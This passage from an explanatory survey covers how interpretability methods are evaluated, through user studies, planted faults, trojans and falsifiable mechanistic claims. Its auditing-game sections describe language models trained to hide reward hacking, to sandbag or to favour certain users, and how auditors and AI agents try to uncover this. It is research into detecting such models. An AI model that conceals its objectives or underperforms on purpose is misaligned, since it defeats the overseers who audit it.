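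Without this comparison, the score measures how well a particular program predicts a neuron's behavior from a particular description. That may be useful for sorting millions of neurons, but it is a metric with no evidence about people to support it.

The distinction is less clear if the intended user is a program. Suppose a company has a language model read descriptions of neurons and raise an alarm when it expects dangerous behaviour. Testing whether this model can predict activations from the descriptions tests the actual user on part of its real task. The result would show whether the model can use the descriptions, but the people who receive the alarms might still be unable to predict the network's behaviour themselves.

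## Testing whether people can find a network's faults

As the apartment-price experiments showed, people can learn to predict a model's outputs without getting better at noticing its mistakes. A more demanding user study has people do the task that the explanation is meant to help with. In safety work, that task is often to find a fault, such as a bias, a shortcut or a hidden behaviour that ordinary testing has missed.

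Researchers can't score participants' answers without knowing what a network's faults are, and in an ordinary network they don't know. If a participant reports that a network relies on skin tone, someone has to investigate to find out whether that is true. If ten participants report nothing, the network may be sound or all ten may have missed the fault. Researchers therefore plant a known fault, usually by altering the training data, and see who finds it.

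Training a network on altered data doesn't guarantee that it learns the fault, so researchers have to check. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained networks to sort hand X-rays by age group. To test a network, they added the same tag to X-rays it had placed in other groups and measured how often its answer changed to "pre-puberty". They treated a network as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every added signal and age group they tested.

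### Biases in an image classifier

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, planted two biases in a network that tells apart two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs points inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. In a narrow range of leg positions, either animal is equally likely. There, they made Stretchies redder and Peekies bluer, so a network could gain accuracy by using colour. They also gave most of the clear-cut Peekies cubic blocks and most of the clear-cut Stretchies round ones. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the right answer.

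To find out what the network had learned, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of the predictions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and the bend of the body 3.6%. By this count, shape and bending matter about equally, although only shape was a planted bias. But changes in shape tended to push the output in a consistent direction, while changes in bending pushed it at random. Even with a planted fault, the researchers had to decide what counted as the right answer, and because of this difference they counted bending as irrelevant. They marked a participant wrong for calling it relevant, even though bending the animal sometimes changed the prediction.

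Participants saw one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 images without explanations, sorted into columns by how strongly the network's output favoured one animal. The second showed counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered step by step to move the network's output towards the other animal. The third showed "concepts", which are groups of images with highlighted regions that produced similar activations. Sixt and colleagues preregistered the study and analysed answers from 192 of the 240 people who completed it. Each person judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network's output, so guessing would score 50%.

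| Attribute | Correct with image grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | 81% | 85% | 32% |

People did worse with concepts than they would have by guessing. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so participants could not tell whether its colour, shape or legs mattered.

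The overall difference between counterfactuals and the plain grid was not statistically significant. Treating every answer as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −2 to +9 percentage points, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which was the hardest to see in the grid, but led some to wrongly suspect the background. The altered images had slightly different backgrounds, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned this took it as a sign that the background was relevant. An auditor looking for hidden biases might accept a few false alarms in return for finding the colour bias more often. However, Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered the comparisons by attribute, so the evidence for this advantage is weaker than the evidence about the overall difference.

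### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Sixt and colleagues gave their participants a list of attributes to consider, but an engineer inspecting a new network has no such list. Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations still help when people haven't been told which fault to look for.

They first compared heatmaps by computer. When an X-ray contained the hospital tag, the heatmaps for a faulty network usually highlighted it. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where there is nothing to highlight. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when a sound network didn't use it, so an engineer who noticed the tag could reject a good network. A blurred background, a fault that is harder to see, barely showed up even for someone looking for it.

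They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants were warned about possible false signals. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses in advance, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

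| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected the faulty network only when they had both a warning and TCAV. Without a warning, all three explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt. But people who saw influential training images also gave the sound network a 3, so this method seems to have made them more cautious without helping them tell the networks apart.

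These ratings are also an indirect measure of whether people found the fault. Sixt and colleagues found in pilot studies that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may also have noticed the false signal and recommended the network anyway.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the user doesn't know the false signal, and argues that some may be effective.

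### Hidden triggers

A fault may also depend on something that never appears in the test data. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a learned link between a trigger and a wrong output. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network classify an image as a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the network classify a photograph as a cicada. The patches and styles worked on 82–100% of the images tested, and the objects on 31–43%.

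A heatmap can reveal a trigger only if the auditor already has an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods such images and compared the resulting heatmaps with the trigger's true position. Most did not clearly outperform a simple edge detector.

They then tested nine methods that need no image of the trigger. These methods start from the suspicious output, such as "bullfrog", and search for image features that produce it. For each trojan and method, 100 people saw ten of the resulting images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Several methods did much better than that, but none reached 50% on average across the 12 trojans, and none was generally successful with styles. Another 100 people, who saw the results of all nine methods together, did better than those who saw any single method, but the difference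 from the best one was not statistically significant.

The task was easier than a real audit because the methods were given the wrong output to investigate and the true trigger was always among the options. A real auditor would have to notice that "bullfrog" was a suspicious answer and think of an emoji as the possible trigger without being prompted.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and other people try to discover what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model had an objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted. They then trained it to conceal this objective when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the study, reports that three of the four teams that investigated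 the model found the objective.

This shows that people can find a concealed objective in a language model. How often they would succeed is still very uncertain, because with only four teams the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, and all four studied the same model. In another game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) planted sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) in some models, and auditors who could only send the models inputs and read the outputs failed to identify which ones were sandbagging.

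Auditing games are hard to repeat. Once the teams know the answer, they can't search the same model again with a different tool, so a new comparison needs new auditors or a new model.

### Giving the search to AI agents

An AI agent can search the same model many times without remembering earlier attempts. Bricken and colleagues (2025) had agents search the model that human teams had searched in Marks and colleagues' game, and Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 models.

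Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark has 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, they made four versions of a language model. They planted the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The stronger method also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

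The investigator was an agent built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each search it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 searches for each combination of target model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches. Three of the extra tools changed how the agent could prompt the target. With text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text, outside the usual chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. With prefilling, its answer has to begin with words the agent has chosen. These tools made almost no difference when the agent had to write all the prompts itself. When a second language model wrote a varied set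 of prompts for it, the success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

User sampling, which has the model write users' messages, shows how such a tool can help. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and treated everyone else normally. In user sampling, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism. Chat alone rarely uncovered it, but with user sampling the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 searches on the two versions with weaker concealment training.

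Tools that examine the network's internals helped less. On models trained on documents, with the weaker concealment training, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. One of these tools, which changed the target model's activations to make it more honest, reduced success across all models to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

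Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it. In two-thirds of the searches that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. In other cases the agent had useful evidence but didn't see what it meant. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming problems, which would have counted as a success in a test of the tool alone. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating.

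Barez and colleagues report a similar difficulty with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These were among the best of the internal tools in AuditBench, but other recent work found that they gave agents no clear gains.

Allowing ten guesses makes the success rates generous, since an auditor who names ten possible faults still has to rule out at least nine. The rates also don't measure how often an agent would report a fault in a sound model, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues' study was better in this respect because it included sound networks.

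### Trust and stand-in tasks

Researchers often ask participants how much they trust a system, or give them an easier task, instead of running a realistic study. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both shortcuts with photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain level, and was right 75% of the time. In the easier task, people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, they judged the meal themselves with the AI's advice. Some explanations showed similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

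In the stand-in task, people trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. In the real task, they trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but they were better at spotting the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. A designer who followed the preferences of the real system's users would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ because predicting the AI's output forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. The experiment shows that preferences can reverse when the task changes. It doesn't show that stand-in tasks always lead to the wrong choice, because preferences in the stand-in task happened to favour the explanation that was better for spotting errors.

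Trust is worth measuring alongside performance because, as Buçinca and colleagues accept, it may affect whether people use an explanation at all. But measuring it with a questionnaire doesn't show whether people trust the system when they should. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations hid the bias than when they revealed it.

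### Explanations that make people accept wrong answers

Measuring people's decisions avoids the problems of questionnaires, but the result can still mislead if the network is more accurate than its users. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the network is right with probability a, and a person accepts its answer with probability r, whether or not it is right. If the person gives the other answer whenever they reject the network's, their accuracy is

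r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a).

If a network is right 87% of the time, an explanation that raises a person's acceptance rate from 60% to 80% can raise their accuracy from 57% to 72% without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In that case, they reject only 20% of the network's errors, compared with 40% before.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that many apparent successes came from studies in which the AI was much more accurate than people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI scored 87.0% by itself, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

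Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This often raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

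For a safety decision, the cases where the network is wrong usually matter most, so a study should report them separately rather than give only an overall accuracy. Changing how people use the system can also reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they made their own decision before seeing the AI's, and the apartment-price experiments suggested the same. Bansal and colleagues instead changed the explanation, also showing the reasons for the alternative answer when the AI was unsure. There were signs that this made people's reliance more appropriate, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

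### The skill of the person searching

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) say in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that many interpretability methods require deep knowledge of a model's internals and of specialised software, which people outside the field often lack. A study of untrained users may therefore underestimate what an expert could find.

Sokol and Vogt describe studies in which AI experts, as well as lay people, misread explanations. For example, a diagram of a decision tree led people to pick the question at the top as the most important factor, although a question's position doesn't determine its importance. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) found, in an experiment on guessing geographical locations, that the best kind of explanation depended partly on users' experience and openness.

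The safest course is therefore application-grounded evaluation with the people or agents who will do the audit. Results for agents may become outdated quickly, since Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may need less help with their tools than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

### Planted faults and natural faults

Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because planting a trojan often creates a strong and simple link between a trigger and an output. Sheshadri and colleagues have the same concern about language models. They trained each target model on one narrow behaviour, and Minder and colleagues had already found that such training changes a small and readable part of what the network represents. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

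Planted faults could help weed out bad tools if they differ from natural faults only in being easier to find, since a tool that can't find an easy fault is unlikely to find a hard one. But a tool may be designed for a different kind of fault, and Casper and colleagues doubt that failing their own benchmark is strong evidence against a method.

Planting the faults in different ways gives some idea of how far the results might apply to other models. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. It was 22.2% on the hardest type, which was trained on example conversations and given the stronger concealment training. On the hardest type, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which type best resembles the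 models auditors will face in future.

This uncertainty affects how much reassurance a search that finds nothing can offer. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a network has a serious fault, and uses a search that never raises false alarms. If the search finds 51.3% of such faults and reports nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 11%:

(0.20 × 0.487) / (0.20 × 0.487 + 0.80) ≈ 0.11.

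If the search finds 22.2% of them, the chance falls only to about 16%. An auditor who measured the search on easy planted faults would be more reassured than the evidence justified.

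## Testing claims about how a network works

A search for unknown faults has no natural end, since the next tool might always turn one up. A specific claim about one part of a network is easier to settle, because an experiment can contradict it. The empirical-science account relies on experiments of this kind. Each test has five steps:

1. Choose a part of the network, such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit.
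2. State a claim about that part that could be false.
3. Derive a prediction from the claim that played no role in forming it.
4. Intervene on the network, or give it new inputs, and check the prediction.
5. Do the same for rival claims, using cases where they disagree.

Step 3 is needed because researchers can always adjust an explanation to fit results they already have. In the earlier example about doctors and teachers, the label "male" failed only on sentences written after somebody had proposed it.

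### Turning a vague claim into a risky one

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and too little on falsifiable claims. It showed how to improve one claim in stages, starting from "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network). Nobody can test this first version, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.

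A slightly better version of the hypothesis predicts that if selectivity is important, researchers will find selective neurons. This could turn out false, but finding some would be only weak evidence that selectivity matters, since they might arise by chance or the network might not need them. The next version makes a causal claim, that ablating single selective neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts how much accuracy will fall and on which inputs, and includes a rival hypothesis for comparison.

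Suppose three neurons respond to curves with selectivities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If the network relies on single neurons, ablating each one in turn should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity, for example by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points. A drop of 3 points for each neuron would refute this prediction, although it would fit the weaker claim that accuracy falls. If the network instead relies on directions spread over many neurons, ablating a curve direction should lower accuracy more than ablating any single neuron does.

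A neuron can be selective for a feature even if the network doesn't depend on that neuron to detect it. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos cite later work by Donnelly and Roegiest, who ablated this neuron and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well as before.

Ablation shows what happens when a neuron is removed from a network that learned with that neuron present. It can't show whether a network has to learn selective neurons at all, so testing that claim requires a different experiment, even if ablation is easier to run. In separate work, Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity for particular image classes during training. The resulting networks needed little of this selectivity to perform well, and some performed better with less.

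### Ten curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) probably made the most thorough early use of this procedure in *Curve Detectors*, a study of ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. They noticed that people who disagree about whether a neuron "detects curves" may have different claims in mind, and they separated four such claims.

| Claim | What it rules out | Main evidence |
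|---|---|---|
| Causality | The neurons respond to something that merely accompanies curves | Images optimised to activate a neuron come out as curves, even when the optimisation rewards variety |
| Generality | They respond only to curves of one size, colour or texture | They respond to drawn curves with many radii, colours and brightnesses |
| Purity | They have a second, unrelated function | Hand-labelled photographs from the whole range of activations |
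| Family | They are unrelated detectors | As an image rotates, one neuron's response fades and another's grows |

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the neurons showed clocks, so someone who looked only at those photographs could have called it a clock detector. To find what caused the neuron to activate, Cammarata and colleagues calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed. They could do this by multiplying activations by weights, because the neuron adds up its inputs before applying its fixed function. When they turned the contributions back into pictures, they saw the curved parts of the photographs.

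The team also tested whether the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation, rather than to curves specifically, since they respond weakly to straight edges. The team drew angles and gradually rounded them into arcs. The neurons fired more strongly as the shapes became rounder, which favors the claim about curves.

The evidence for purity is more mixed. Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without a curve. His labels matched the activations well, and the strongest activations came from curves. But the neuron fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and he could see no curve in many of the weak cases.

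The team therefore weighted each case by its activation. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on 90 images and an activation of 10 on 10 others, the strong cases make up 10% of the images but 53% (100/190) of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the real neuron's output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and their contribution pictures showed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having none. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. Cammarata also reported that after looking at hundreds of curves he had trouble telling faint ones from afterimages. A second labeller would have made the test stronger.

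The most demanding test was to build the neurons by hand. Olah and colleagues had read an algorithm for detecting curves from the network's weights. Each curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, at positions that follow the arc, and negative weights from simpler detectors with the opposite orientation. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the team used this algorithm to write a small program that set the weights of an artificial network, with hundreds of neurons over five layers, without any training.

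The hand-written neurons responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the learned ones, across a range of radii and orientations. There would have been little reason to expect this if the team had misread the weights. A harder test replaces the learned neurons in the trained network with the hand-written ones and measures how much of the network's accuracy on photographs remains, because a copy that matches on clean drawings could still go wrong on cluttered images.

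The ten neurons leave gaps in the circle of orientations, and Gorton (2024) later found sparse autoencoder features that fill them. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that neurons and sparse autoencoder features both break up a single continuous structure, in which the position of the activations indicates the curve's orientation. Its method learns features in groups, and one group covers every orientation. This later work doesn't contradict the claims about what the ten neurons respond to, but it suggests that single neurons are a poor unit for describing how the network represents orientation.

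### Different algorithms for the same sums

Nobody can test a curve detector on every possible photograph, but researchers can test a network on every possible input if it only does arithmetic on a small set of numbers. Addition modulo 5, for example, keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which has only 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and worked out how it found the answers.

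The network represents each number as a point on a circle. With p possible numbers and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/p. The network stores the number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It then combines them using a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and the matching rule for the sine. This amounts to turning through one angle and then the other. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

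cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which means c is the correct answer. The network uses several values of k, called frequencies, and adds up weighted scores from all of them.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5, with two frequencies and equal weights, the scores are:

| Answer c | 3 + 4 − c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
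|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The correct answer, 2, scores highest with either frequency alone, but its lead grows from 0.69 to 2.5 when the network uses both. Several frequencies help because the lead from a single one can be very small. Modulo 113, it would be only about 0.0015, because neighbouring numbers are so close together on the circle.

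If this account is right and the network adds by using a few frequencies, removing them should destroy its ability to add, and removing all the others should not hurt performance. Many looser explanations would not imply this. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the rest slightly improved it.

The same account turned out to be wrong for some very similar networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and found that other networks used a different one, the Pizza. Both place numbers on circles, so finding circles in a network doesn't show which it uses. Where the Clock adds the two angles, the Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points and works out the answer from the midpoint's position. Its score for each answer is roughly

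|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Because of the extra factor in the Pizza, researchers can tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether the scores depend on the difference between the two numbers as well as on their sum. On an ordinary 12-hour dial, with k = 1, consider 5 + 5 and 2 + 8. Both make 10, so the Clock gives them the same scores. The Pizza's factor is 1 for 5 + 5 but 0 for 2 + 8, because 2 and 8 are on opposite sides of the dial and their midpoint is the centre. When the factor is 0, every answer gets the same score, so the network needs another frequency to find the right one.

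Zhong and colleagues found that which algorithm a network learned depended on design settings such as its width and how much it used attention. Some networks seemed to run several algorithms at once. So a claim that passed every test on one network could be false of another that gave the same answers.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The Clock is behaviourally faithful to a Pizza network that always adds correctly, but not explanatorily faithful.

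Researchers have had a similar dispute about how networks perform more general operations, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and in effect multiply the matrices. Later that year, Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and concluded that the neurons instead sort rearrangements into sets related to smaller groups within the full group.

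Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested these accounts against each other in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), using compact proofs, the measure of understanding that Gross and colleagues had proposed. With their own account, which drew on both earlier ones, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained, about three times faster than by checking every case. They got no such guarantee for the rest. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee for any of the networks, which suggests that those explanations were incomplete, though it doesn't prove them false.

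### Causal scrubbing

The tests of modular addition suited one unusual network. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2022, is a more general way to test a claim about what each part of a network does. The idea is that if a component carries only one piece of information, replacing its activation with one from another input that shares that information should make no difference.

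The doctor neuron shows how this works. If it carries only whether a sentence is about a doctor, the experimenter can take its activation on a sentence about a female doctor and use it in a sentence about a male doctor. If it carries only gender, she can swap activations between male doctors and male teachers. For a whole circuit, she does this at every component at once:

1. Write down which components matter and what information each one carries.
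2. For each of these components, pick another input at random that agrees on that information, and copy over its activation.
3. Give every component that supposedly doesn't matter an activation from any random input.
4. Measure the network's loss, a number that is higher when its predictions are worse.

The result needs a scale. Suppose the network's loss is 3.0 normally, 5.0 when its outputs come from randomly chosen inputs, and 3.2 after scrubbing. Then

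share of loss recovered = (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9.

So the swaps preserved 90% of the network's advantage over random outputs. If a rival claim permits swaps that give a loss of 4.6, those swaps preserve only 0.4 / 2.0 = 20% of that advantage, and the experimenter has good reason to reject the claim. But the test can distinguish the two claims only on inputs where they permit different swaps. In the original training sentences, profession and gender always went together, so both claims would have permitted the same swaps and received the same score.

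A high share can also come from a claim that is true but explains nothing. If someone claims that every component carries everything about the input, the test allows no swaps between different inputs, so the loss doesn't change and the share recovered is 1. The experimenter should also report how much the claim allows to vary and, as with circuit scores, how the result differs between inputs.

The 0.9 resembles the circuit scores described earlier, but here it tests a claim about one network. How strongly it supports the claim depends on whether the claim could easily have failed and whether rival claims did worse. A benchmark designer could instead apply two circuit-finding methods to fifty networks and rank the methods by the average share they recover. That average would be a metric in the sense of the metric-based account, and someone could read the ranking without knowing any of the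 claims the methods produced.

A test of a claim can also gradually turn into a metric. If a researcher revises a claim twenty times, keeping each change that raises the share recovered, a final score of 0.9 measures how well she fitted the claim to those inputs. She needs new inputs or a different kind of intervention to test whether the claim is right.

Some researchers have tried to replace such scores with pass-or-fail results. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned the properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests, one of which checks for redundant connections. A well-known circuit for continuing repeated patterns passed two of the three strictest tests, and a circuit for completing descriptions of computer functions passed the redundancy test. A circuit that fails a test can still be useful, because the tests describe an ideal. The study also found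 ways to improve the circuits it examined.

Researchers also need to check that any test they use can distinguish true circuits from false ones, for example by trying it on the networks in *InterpBench* (2024).

### What people can learn by looking

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that in a young field, thinking of a claim is harder than testing it, and usually depends on looking closely at data and pictures. They warn against summary statistics, which reduce a large body of data to one number. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same averages, spreads and correlation but look completely different when plotted.

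Researchers can use a statistic to distinguish between two hypotheses if they already know which two to compare. Olah and Jermyn doubt that interpretability is at that stage. They compare it to nineteenth-century physics, when someone listing possible sources of the Sun's energy could not have included nuclear reactions. In their own research, summary statistics made a new way of training sparse autoencoders look promising, until they examined the features and found that the statistics had misled them.

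One proposal is that a researcher can trust a qualitative result if it shows a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Examples include Robert Hooke's drawings of cells and the weights between curve detectors. On this view, such a result would still be trustworthy even if the researcher had searched through hundreds of uninteresting cases to find it.

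Leavitt and Morcos had already given reasons to distrust this kind of evidence. A vivid picture can make people feel they understand something, whether or not the picture is accurate. Researchers may pick the examples that suit them, and may see what they expect, as people do in inkblots. An image optimised to activate a neuron can also be quite unlike what the neuron normally responds to. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random static, but whose optimised image is a plain grey square.

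The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Olah and Jermyn accept that people can easily fool themselves with qualitative work, and they exclude many heatmaps from their argument because the structure in them may come from the photograph. Leavitt and Morcos accept that hypotheses come from intuition. The remaining question is how much a researcher can conclude from a striking pattern. The pattern in the curve detectors' weights shows that they contain real structure, but Olah and Jermyn themselves say that people could still argue about what it means. Researchers needed the rounded angles and the hand-written neurons to settle more of that question.

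In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers with most weights set to zero so that the circuits for simple tasks would be small enough to read. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a forum post that reproduces their main results, presents evidence that these circuits don't match what the models compute.

### How far the method reaches in large models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by their employer, Anthropic. To form a claim, they replaced part of the model with a stand-in built from more readable features and traced which features influenced which others on a single prompt. They then tested the claim by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

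In one example, researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing suggested that the model first worked out "Texas" and then used it to reach "Austin", but it could have simply memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers replaced the activity that represented Texas with activity that represented California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link, its answer should have stayed the same. Tracing also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both routes.

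In another case, the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended with "rabbit". A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would not need these features so early. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

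These experiments meet the standard of the empirical-science account quite well, because the predictions were specific and could have failed, but their scope is limited. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only part of the mechanism. The stand-in doesn't reproduce everything in the original model. The method also takes as given which words the model attends to, so it can't explain behaviour that depends mainly on how the model directs its attention. Each tracing covers only one prompt, so someone who knows how the model found the capital of Texas still has to test whether it finds other facts in the same way.

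Lee and colleagues think causal methods produce falsifiable claims more often than other interpretability methods do, but they rate these claims as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. In their view, an engineer could use such a claim to fix a fault only if the component it describes had a stable role, changing that component had predictable effects, and there was a clear criterion for success. Current methods often don't meet these conditions.

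Stability can be a problem even in a network much smaller than a language model. *FlyHack* (2026) tested rival claims about a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose connections follow a map of the fly's real neurons. Even with this fixed wiring, the circuits that preserved the behaviour differed between trained versions of the model and depended on how the researcher represented a circuit. The size of an effect varied with the intervention. *FlyHack* therefore recommends that every claim specify the family of models, the intervention, the way of representing the circuit and the trained network for which it holds. Identifiability is the problem of whether the evidence can single out one circuit at all.

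### A natural science of artificial objects

Supporters of this approach often compare it to biology. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability is a natural science, even though the objects it studies are artificial and formal. A neural network is a mathematical function that people built, and anyone with the weights can calculate its output exactly. Researchers can also measure every activation exactly, repeat every experiment perfectly and change any part of the network. They still don't know why it handles new inputs as it does, so they propose explanations and try to refute them. A biologist who knew the position of every molecule in a cell would be in a similar situation.

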